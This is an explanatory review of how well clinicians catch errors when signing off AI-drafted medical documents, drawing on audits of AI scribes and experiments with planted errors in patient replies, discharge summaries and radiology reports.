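# Human review of AI drafts in medicine: why sign-off misses plausible errors, and which review designs catch more

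## What a clinician's sign-off is supposed to catch

Language models, which are programs trained to produce text, now draft many documents for clinicians, including replies to patients' messages, visit notes, summaries of hospital stays and radiology reports. A clinician reads the draft, edits it where necessary and approves it before it enters the medical record or goes to the patient. Hospitals rely on this reading and approval, called the sign-off, to catch factual errors in the draft.

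### From source to signature

Every draft has a source it should be faithful to. For a reply to a patient, the source is the patient's message and chart. The patient writes through an online portal, and the model drafts an answer from the message, often with some information from the chart. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the draft appears below the patient's message, and the clinician either edits it or writes a reply from scratch. Sending the reply is the sign-off, and no later step can catch an error before it reaches the patient.

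AI tools called "ambient scribes" draft visit notes. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the tool records the consultation, transcribes it and condenses the transcript into a note, often following a template and sometimes drawing on the existing record. It may also draft referral letters and suggest clinical codes. The software can transcribe a drug name incorrectly, or the model can make a mistake when summarising a correct transcript. The clinician sees the finished note and, by approving it, files it in the record. Some products don't let the clinician open the transcript as well, and NHS England tells buyers to ask about this.

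NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that an organisation could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Once they are deleted, the note can be checked only against the memories of the people who were in the room.

A discharge summary has a much larger source: the admission note, daily progress notes, test results and medication orders from a whole hospital stay, written by many people. The model receives some or all of this and writes an account of why the patient came in, what the staff did, which medicines changed and what should happen next. The doctor sees a few pages of continuous text and can usually open the source documents one at a time. Signing sends the summary to the clinicians who take over the patient's care, most of whom will never read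 the underlying notes.

In radiology, the source is the image. One kind of tool drafts both the findings and the conclusion from the scan; another drafts only the conclusion, from findings the radiologist has dictated. Signing makes the report final and releases it to the doctor who ordered the scan. The radiologist has the draft and the images on screen together, so access to the source is rarely a problem, but checking the draft against the scan means interpreting the scan, which is the work the draft was supposed to shorten.

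### How common drafting is, and what it saves

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked US physicians in January and February 2026 which AI tools they used in their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. The share was 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 19% for draft replies to portal messages, up from 9% in 2024. The categories overlap and none is specific to discharge summaries or radiology reports, so the figures give only a rough idea of scale. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) drew on that many notes from 1,295 clinicians in a single European health system.

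AI scribes save clinicians a little time. epocrates' *AI scribe reduces charting burden, increases visits* (2026) reports the main result of a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five US centres. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation (about 10%) but only 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall (about 3%). The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* quotes the researchers' suggestion that clinicians put some of the saved time into other tasks, including reviewing documentation for accuracy.

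Randomised trials have found similar results. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual methods. One scribe, Nabla, cut documentation time by nearly 10% compared with usual care, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Both scribes also produced clinically significant inaccuracies (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*). A second trial found a saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day (Consultant360, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*).

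The case is weaker for patient messages. In three of the early live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians took to read, write or act on replies, although the clinicians reported less exhaustion. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies.

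*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study presented in July 2026, estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need. The team collected about 146,000 patient portal messages with clinicians' replies. They used nearly all of these to train models and scored drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages. No clinician in the study edited an AI draft, because the hospital was not using them on live messages. Another language model compared each draft with a clinician's own reply and counted what the clinician would have had to add and delete.

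The resulting score combines precision (the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply) with recall (the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers). If additions and deletions take equal effort, the score estimates how much editing the draft saves. The best commercial model in the test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a precision of 0.20, meaning that four-fifths of its text had no counterpart in the clinician's reply. Its recall was 0.43, and the estimated saving was 26%. But when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the saving was only 24%. Much of the mismatch may therefore be ordinary disagreement between clinicians about what to say, so the score cannot be used to count errors.

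Some of the differences do matter for safety. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies and 2% of drafts from small models without special adaptation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on a reflux drug who wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

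Dartmouth also warns in its announcement that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. The team inferred this without measuring editing time, which it has left to future work. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

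### The safety argument and its premises

AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician in this arrangement as "the final filter", and adds that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. For the filter to work on a given error, four things have to be true:

1. The reviewer reads the whole draft.
2. The reviewer can reach the source.
3. The reviewer notices the discrepancy.
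4. The reviewer corrects it.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for human oversight, sets similar conditions. The signs of a problem must be accessible and timely, and the overseer must be able to detect them and have the means to intervene.

Review usually removes an error only if all four premises hold, so small weaknesses multiply. If, for illustration, each premise held 90% of the time given that the ones before it held, review would remove about 66% of errors (0.9⁴). Some errors don't require every premise to hold, because a reviewer can recognise them from medical knowledge alone, as with an impossible dose.

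Sign-off can fail at several points. Clinicians may skim long drafts. An AI scribe may not show them the transcript, and the chart behind a discharge summary may take an hour to read. Plausible errors are the hardest to notice. These are false or missing statements that read normally and can be found only by comparing the draft with the source or with medical knowledge. If the draft omits a fact that belongs there, nothing on the page shows that it is missing. A reviewer who does notice an error may judge it too minor to fix, or replace it with another mistake.

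A signature shows who is responsible for the text, but not whether they reviewed it well. NHS England makes the user of an AI scribe responsible and accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and requires a check every time. It also offers a model sentence for letters, stating that a professional has reviewed the content and takes responsibility for it. A letter would carry the same sentence whether the professional compared it with the transcript line by line or glanced at it for five seconds. The EU's data protection supervisor applies a more demanding test, which counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

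Editing logs alone also don't show how many errors clinicians catch. A draft signed unchanged may have been correct, or the clinician may have missed an error. Large collections of editing data, such as that of Sanmark and colleagues, some of whom work for the scribe's vendor, show how much clinicians change. To learn how many errors they catch, a researcher needs to know which errors were in the drafts.

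Regulators nonetheless rely on clinician review. Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* reports that the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, does not regulate a scribe as a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A scribe that places orders without such review does count as a device.

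EU law acknowledges the reviewer's weakness more openly. The current text of Article 14 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Medical software falls under the later date only if it needs a third-party conformity assessment, according to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, so Article 14 will not apply to every drafting tool.

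### Measuring what review catches

The detection rate is the share of errors in the drafts that the reviewer notices and corrects. The residual error rate is the share of signed documents that still contain an error. A false alarm is a correct statement that the reviewer treats as an error.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain one serious error each. If reviewers catch a third of the errors, which is about what researchers have measured in ordinary review, they sign roughly 33 faulty documents, a residual error rate of 3.3%. If they catch 85%, they sign 7 or 8. The residual rate is the share of drafts that are faulty multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss, provided that corrections introduce no new errors.

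A low residual rate can therefore be misleading. If a better model made a serious error in only 10 of 1,000 drafts and nobody read any of them, 10 faulty documents would go out, fewer than the 33 above, even though review had contributed nothing.

A reviewer can reach any detection rate by distrusting enough of the text, but this also produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, therefore separates performance into two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct text, and the criterion is how much suspicion it takes before the reviewer acts. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate AI outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, such as accuracy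 and agreement with the AI, do not reveal whether a system's design has shifted the criterion.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose each draft counts as one decision, and the reviewer who catches a third of the 50 errors also wrongly changes 2% of the 950 sound drafts, or 19 documents. The hospital then asks the reviewer to be more suspicious, and the reviewer complies without getting any better at telling sound drafts from faulty ones. On the theory's standard assumptions (bell-shaped distributions of suspicion, equally wide for sound and faulty drafts), catching 85% of the errors would then mean wrongly changing about 28% of the sound drafts, or roughly 265 documents. Few clinics could handle that many false alarms, and they would lose the time that drafting had saved.

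Accepting most drafts can also be reasonable. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a lean towards accepting the AI's advice improves the joint result when the AI is more accurate than the person, but it also lets through some wrong advice. To catch more errors without raising many false alarms, the reviewer needs higher sensitivity. That depends on whether the source is within reach, whether the reviewer has the time and knowledge to use it, and how different a wrong statement looks from the correct ones around it.

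## Errors that read as true

A reviewer who carefully reads only the draft will catch some errors, but not plausible ones. This section separates five kinds of error because they call for different checks. Most of the examples come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial AI scribes.

- A slip visible on the page: one note gave a patient's temperature as 13.7°C, when the patient had said 37°C. A reader needs no source to see that 13.7°C is wrong. The same entry also contained an error that a reader could not see. The patient had taken the temperature at home, and the note listed it as an observed vital sign.
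- A contradiction within the draft: a patient's maternal grandmother had had breast cancer. The note gave the cancer to the patient's mother, which contradicted its own history section. A reader who compares the two passages knows that one is wrong, but needs the source to know which.
- A contradiction of the source: a doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note had "500mg up to four times daily", half the dose. Statements with no basis in the source belong here too. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.
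- An omission: a clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered. The note recorded a new prescription and nothing about allergies.
- A statement faithful to the source but medically wrong: suppose a patient with arthritis says that they take their methotrexate every day, and the note records this correctly. Patients with arthritis should take methotrexate once a week, and daily doses can kill.

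Careful reading can find visible slips and internal contradictions. The other three types of error are the plausible ones. Comparing the draft with the source finds statements that contradict the source. It also finds omissions if the reviewer starts from the source and looks for each fact in the draft. It doesn't catch the methotrexate error, because the note and the transcript agree.

Sometimes the wrong statement also matches what the clinician remembers. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five visits in Spanish and English and scripted 20 interpreter mistakes into them. Of the two AI scribes, one repeated 11 of the mistakes in its notes and the other repeated 12. When a caregiver said the patient's throat itched, the interpreter said it was burning, and both scribes' notes recorded a burning throat. A Spanish speaker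 with the recording could have found the error, but a clinician who relied on the interpreter would have remembered hearing what was in the note.

Language models can also miss false claims that are already in the chart. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues, who tested 20 models with material that included real discharge notes. The models' safety filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones when familiar clinical language surrounded them.

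### Why fluent drafts give fewer warnings

People who write in a hurry tend to leave half-finished sentences, misspelt drug names or gaps where results should be, and a reviewer can use these to decide which passages to check. A language model writes equally smooth sentences whether it took a fact from the transcript or made it up, so the quality of the writing no longer helps the reviewer decide where to look.

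A garbled word in a transcript is a visible sign of an error, but the model may turn it into a real word that fits the sentence when it writes the note. In the Fox audit, Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five scribes. Four of them produced transcripts, which averaged 13.9 errors per visit, and about a fifth of those errors reached the note. One of the five scribes was especially prone to replacing a term with an unrelated one that suited the context.

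Models also fill gaps that a person would probably leave blank, and a blank would prompt the reviewer to ask what was missing. When a patient's name was inaudible, the scribes in the Fox audit supplied one, which in one note was "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had GPT-4 summarize 100 emergency department notes from which software had removed identifying details and some clinical words. GPT-4 filled in the removed text 15 times. In one summary it wrote that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

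Overall quality scores are a poor guide to serious errors. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran eight simulated consultations through seven commercial scribes. A doctor scored each summary out of 50 on a standard scale of note quality, and five of the seven products had a median score of at least 45.5. Every product made errors, and the scores correlated only weakly with the number and severity of those errors. The scale's accuracy item tracked errors better, but the doctor who scored it had the recordings and transcripts. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes and found that every product omitted information, yet every product's notes were rated good or excellent.

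Fluent writing may also make clinicians check less, though there is little evidence on this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

### Why omissions are a different task

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, suggested that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. A reviewer who reads a false statement only has to recognise that it is wrong, but to catch an omission they have to recall the missing fact from the visit and notice that it isn't in the draft. Omissions are even harder to catch if the clinician sees several more patients before reviewing the notes.

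A reviewer can check a note against a transcript instead of relying on memory, but most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (Hossain, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 rehabilitation sessions. The transcripts averaged 2,189 words and the therapists' own notes averaged 163, about one-thirteenth as many. A reviewer looking for omissions therefore has to decide which of the many things missing from the note matter.

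In an experiment with planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the audit. The argument from recall is reasonable, but it may not describe how physicians perform in practice. The gap between omissions and false statements is clearer for AI checkers, which did little better than chance on omissions in the paper's own tests.

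### The August 2026 census

Fox and colleagues' audit, which they call a census, covers 142 consultations: 57 recorded UK-style primary care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 simulated US outpatient visits, and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. Of the three products, one generated two notes per consultation, in different formats, and the others generated one each. One consultation was missing for two of the products, leaving 565 notes. None of the products had access to a patient record.

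AI models did most of the checking. Claude Opus 5 read every note twelve times, looking for one known type of failure in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these candidates with the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could. A third model settled disagreements. This panel verified 618 findings.

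At least one verified finding appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because one product received transcripts and the other two received audio. The 618 findings include repeats, since two searches could find the same error, and the team estimates that they represent about 265 distinct errors.

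The largest group, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. Another 93 were invented names or sexes, 53 were diagnoses that the clinician stated but the note omitted (all from one product), and 44 were calendar dates made up from phrases like "yesterday". A scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided some of these. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a verified finding falls to 24.8%.

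Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had an examination section describing the patient's rash. The panel verified 42 findings of this type, from ten consultations. Fox and colleagues give no rate because they had no reliable record of which other consultations were remote. Visit notes normally include an examination section, so a doctor reading the note later would see nothing odd. The clinician who made the call could recognise the error, but only by reading that section and comparing it with what had happened.

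The team produced all of these notes for the study by running the consultations through the products in June and August 2026, and no clinician signed them. The 31.3% is therefore the share of drafts that contained errors before review, and does not measure how many of those errors a clinician would have missed. The study also did not check clinician-written notes in the same way, so it cannot show whether the scribes do worse than clinicians.

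Clinicians checked only small samples of the findings. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician outside the study upheld 12 of 12. The authors sell tools for evaluating AI but used none of their commercial products in the census.

### How the instruction changed the count

The team then tested how far the result depended on the panel's instructions. They had Claude Opus 5 rejudge all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes, keeping the model, notes and transcripts the same. The original instruction was to reject paraphrases, reasonable clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial, and to reject when in doubt. The new one was to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

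The model accepted 121 candidate errors (9.3%) under the strict instruction and 1,023 (79.0%) under the lenient one, including all 121. The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Acceptance increased most for text under the wrong heading, from 4.3% by the full panel to 88.5% by the lenient reviewer.

The choice of model also mattered, but less. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 accepted 17.8% of the candidates and found an error in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5 did. The headline figure of 31.3% therefore reflects the strict instruction, applied mostly by a model that was itself strict.

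Neither standard is the correct one. The two clinicians who checked the findings also saw 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. This suggests clinicians are closer to the lenient standard. But they rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown. Clinicians also disagree with one another. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

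Any detection rate depends on which standard defines an error. In the 115 notes, the full panel counted 134 errors, and the lenient reviewer counted those 134 and 889 more. Suppose a clinician had reviewed the notes and corrected 90 of the 134 and none of the others. If each finding counts as one error, the clinician's detection rate is 67% by the panel's standard and 9% by the lenient one. The number of false alarms also depends on the standard. If the clinician had also moved some misplaced sentences to the right heading, many of those changes would count as unnecessary by the panel's standard, but most would count as corrected errors by the lenient one.

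Researchers who plant errors in drafts avoid part of this problem because they decide beforehand what counts as an error. The detection rates they measure apply to errors like the ones they planted.

### Why audits disagree about omissions

Most audits of AI-written notes have found far more omissions than false statements. The oldest one below, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), tested a general chatbot rather than a commercial scribe.

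| Audit | What it tested | How it identified errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Experts used a list of key facts for each case | 86.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | Seven scribes | Reviewers compared each summary with the transcript | 83.8% |
| Biro and colleagues | Two scribes | Residents checked notes of visits they had just acted out | 83% and 54% |
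| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | Graders used a list of key facts for each case | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes | AI models searched for errors, and an AI panel tried to reject them | 23.1% |

The census is the outlier mainly because of its panel. Its search for omissions returned 1,284 candidates, the most of its eleven targeted searches, but the panel verified only 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of the candidates for fabricated content. A model can verify a fabrication by establishing that the transcript doesn't contain it, but to verify an omission it has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note. The panel was told to reject doubtful cases, and there is nearly always some reason to doubt that a fact belonged. If the panel had verified omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

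The panel also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note. Of 40 rejected omissions that the team examined, 10 were facts that the note gave in another section. The auditor's rules determine whether a drug allergy recorded only in the history counts as missing from the allergy list.

A list of key facts pushes the result the other way, because a grader who works through it will notice every absence but has less reason to look for invented statements that aren't on it. Hossain and colleagues point out that using a clinician's own note as the standard brings other distortions. The clinician may have written down something that nobody said aloud, which then counts as an omission by the scribe. Clinicians' notes also leave things out. The Fox team compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every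 note. In one collection, missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies.

Some of the variation comes from the products. Biro and colleagues tested two scribes with the same reviewers and definitions, and omissions made up 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of the other's. The input a scribe receives also matters. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that received visual input of the patient's medicines as well as audio of the conversation. Only 10 of its 46 errors were omissions, and the rest were wrong entries.

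Audits give different figures when they count the notes that contain errors instead of the errors themselves. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission, close to the 18% that physicians reported for their own AI-drafted notes in a pilot at UC Davis (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). Williams and colleagues found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's emergency summaries, invented statements in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. Counting by sentence gives much lower rates. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues that found rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions, though 44% of the inventions were serious enough to affect care.

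Frequency is also a poor guide to harm. Doctors in the Draper study rated 18.8% of invented statements and 17.6% of factual inaccuracies as severe, but only 5.3% of omissions. Because omissions were common, they still made up 60% of severe errors. The one error that Anderson and colleagues rated as potentially fatal was a false statement. A clinician had planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start intravenous antibiotics, but according to the note, the clinician would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

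## How many errors clinicians catch in ordinary review of AI drafts

Few researchers have given clinicians AI drafts with known errors and counted the corrections. The clearest such test used draft replies to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (April 2025), Biro and colleagues reported that primary care physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and that most of these physicians rated the drafts as safe to use.

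### Twenty physicians and four flawed replies

The team recruited 20 practising physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 patient messages in a simulation. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the 18 replies contained an error, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

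- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

A physician who knows the medicine can spot the misspelling without checking anything else. The vaccine advice reads normally, and only someone who knows the current guidance would question it. The reviewer has to do more to catch the two missed emergencies. General advice about stomach viruses can be correct and still be the wrong answer for this child, so the physician has to make the diagnosis from the message and then notice that the draft doesn't mention it.

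In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four flawed AI drafts, and the average physician missed 66.6% of them. No more than seven physicians caught any one error, and only five caught the one in the ketoacidosis reply, the worst result. One physician fixed all four drafts.

Biro's team counted corrections, so a physician who noticed the misspelt name but let it pass as harmless was counted as missing it. That may explain why this error, the most visible of the four, got through about as often as the others. It is less likely to explain the misses on the ketoacidosis reply, since few physicians would knowingly leave that error uncorrected.

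For each flawed draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the reply unchanged, and at least 13 missed the error. So at least four physicians per flawed draft edited something else in the reply but left the error in. A hospital that used editing logs to check whether its staff were reviewing drafts would have counted these physicians as careful reviewers.

After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy, 16 that they reduced mental workload, 15 that they were safe to use and 14 that they were accurate. But 19 of the physicians had sent at least one unsafe or incorrect reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. Their opinion had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of these errors. Even so, a clinician's confidence in a drafting tool is a poor guide to how many of its errors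 that clinician catches.

All of the physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have written better replies without them. A physician writing without a draft would have no outdated vaccine advice to overlook, but might still mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. Medical Economics lists several possible explanations for the misses, including automation bias, fatigue from overwork and a failure to consider other diagnoses once the draft has offered a believable one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no comparison group.

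### What 80 judgements can support

Twenty physicians who each review four errors make 80 judgements. If all 80 were independent, a detection rate of one-third would have a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 44%.

The 80 judgements aren't independent, because a physician who reads one draft carefully probably reads the next one carefully too. Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgements per physician and *ρ* is the correlation between judgements by the same physician. If *ρ* were 0.3, for example, the divisor for four judgements each would be 1.9, so the 80 judgements would carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. The interval would then widen to about 21% to 49%.

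This correction deals only with the choice of physicians. The choice of errors matters at least as much, and the study used only four, each in a single message. Recruiting 2,000 physicians would have measured the detection of those four errors very precisely, but not the detection of any others. If the researchers had added a fifth error, such as an impossible body temperature, that 19 of the 20 physicians caught, the overall detection rate would have risen from 33% to about 46%, while a fifth error that nobody caught would have lowered it to about 27%.

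Fox and colleagues' comparison of omissions with false statements in this experiment has the same problem, and they call it indicative only. Physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of each type, but with four errors in total, even a large difference between the two could have gone unnoticed.

It is also unclear which way the simulation biased the result. Physicians may read more carefully than they do at the end of a clinic if they know that researchers will look at their edits, but they may read less carefully if a missed error can't harm a real child.

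### Three minutes to edit a hospital summary

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. New York University's health system tested an AI tool for drafting it before introducing the tool on its wards. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared the AI drafts with the hospital courses that the patients' own doctors had written for the same 100 general medicine admissions, each lasting four to eight days.

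Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions. They had ten minutes with the patient's chart, then three minutes to improve each version. Nobody told them which one came from the AI. The team had trained them to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of "confabulations" (invented or erroneous entries).

Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions without knowing who had written what. They also had ten minutes with each chart. Two of them judged each pair, which gave 200 comparisons.

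The senior doctors found the edited AI versions more complete. On invented content, they saw no difference in 129 of 200 comparisons, preferred the version by the patient's doctors in 52, and preferred the AI version in 19. They called the difference slight in 43 of those 52. On a scale from −10 to 10, the average disadvantage for the AI versions was just under one point. The effect was small, but when the senior doctors saw a difference, they judged the AI version worse nearly three times out of four.

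The residents didn't know which draft a machine had written, so deference to a machine can't explain the result. A few may have guessed, because the AI drafts were all close to 280 words long while the doctors' versions varied widely. But guessing would have affected the result only if those residents trusted the AI more than a colleague.

Two explanations remain. The AI drafts may have contained more invented content to begin with, or the residents may have found it harder to spot in them. The study can't separate these explanations or provide a detection rate, because the senior doctors rated only the edited versions and the comparison didn't include a count of the inventions in the originals.

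The tool described by Small and colleagues couldn't fit a whole chart into the model, so it summarised each note, combined those into daily summaries and wrote the hospital course from them. They report that these summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. The senior doctors attributed many of the invented statements to errors of this type and to awkward wording. A wrong sequence is very hard to catch in a three-minute review. If a draft says that a patient's fever came down before the antibiotic was changed, when it came down afterwards, a reader who checks only that each event happened will find both in the chart and miss the error.

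In the study by Small and colleagues, somewhat more invented content remained in the AI versions after trained reviewers had edited them. This could happen without the draft influencing anyone, so their claim to have the first evidence that AI drafts may lead time-pressed clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now is a little stronger than the data allow.

The residents changed 31.5% of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8% in the doctors' versions, and the team took the lower figure as a sign that the AI drafts were better. Given the ratings for completeness, better quality probably explains part of the difference. But residents also edit less when they overlook errors, so the lower figure could also reflect errors that were harder to see in the AI drafts.

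The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and newer models can take in a whole chart without the intermediate summaries. The raters also agreed only moderately. Two senior doctors gave the same rating between 26% and 47% of the time, depending on the question. They had ten minutes for a stay of nearly six days, so they must have missed some inventions themselves.

### Two tests with better results

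A South Korean experiment gave a more encouraging result, though for only one error. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested a small language model that runs on a hospital's own computers and drafts discharge notes for emergency patients. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds by hand to 32 seconds with AI drafts.

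The team then searched the 50 drafts for errors and found six omissions and one invented passage, which said that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they hadn't. Five of the six physicians removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

The detection rate was 83%, but this covers only one error, and with six physicians the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. The order of the sessions also helped the reviewers. Each had read the case and written their own account shortly before seeing the draft, so they already knew what the emergency department had done. Clinicians who sign AI drafts to save time don't normally write the note themselves first.

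Song and colleagues also checked whether the physicians' handwritten notes contained the items missing from the drafts. In 21 of 36 notes (six cases, six physicians) they did not, and Song and colleagues concluded that the items were not very important, though in the other 15 the physician had thought the item worth including. The comparison is a fair way to judge how much the omissions matter, but it doesn't show how often the physicians restored a missing item when they edited the draft.

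Three other emergency physicians scored all the notes without knowing how each was produced. For correctness, they gave the unedited AI drafts 4.45 out of 5, the edited drafts 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. Completeness followed the same order. On these scores, editing made the drafts more concise and very slightly less correct. The differences are small, the scorers agreed poorly on correctness, and the gap between edited and unedited drafts disappeared when the team counted only the first time each scorer saw a case. Still, if the drafts contained few errors, the physicians had little to correct and just as many chances to introduce mistakes.

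In the second test, described in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) asked one qualified radiologist and two residents to report 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a draft for half of the scans and from a standard template for the rest. The drafts imitated what a model might write after looking at the scan. GPT-4 made them by inserting findings from the original radiologists' reports into the template, and for half of the scans it also added one to three errors, such as a false finding or a missing one.

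An experienced radiologist checked the signed reports and found 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with the drafts (about eight in 30 reports) and 0.38 with the template (about 11 in 29). Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts. Acosta and colleagues concluded that drafts can save time without reducing accuracy, even when some of them contain errors.

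The experiment was too small to establish that. If the reports are treated as independent, the true difference with the drafts could plausibly range from 0.45 fewer errors per report to 0.23 more, which would be an increase of about 60%.

The comparison was also unusual because both groups were, in effect, correcting prefilled text. The standard template described a normal chest, so for every abnormal scan it contained false statements that the reader had to notice and change. The drafts had a further advantage because the software highlighted every passage that described an abnormality, which draws attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones.

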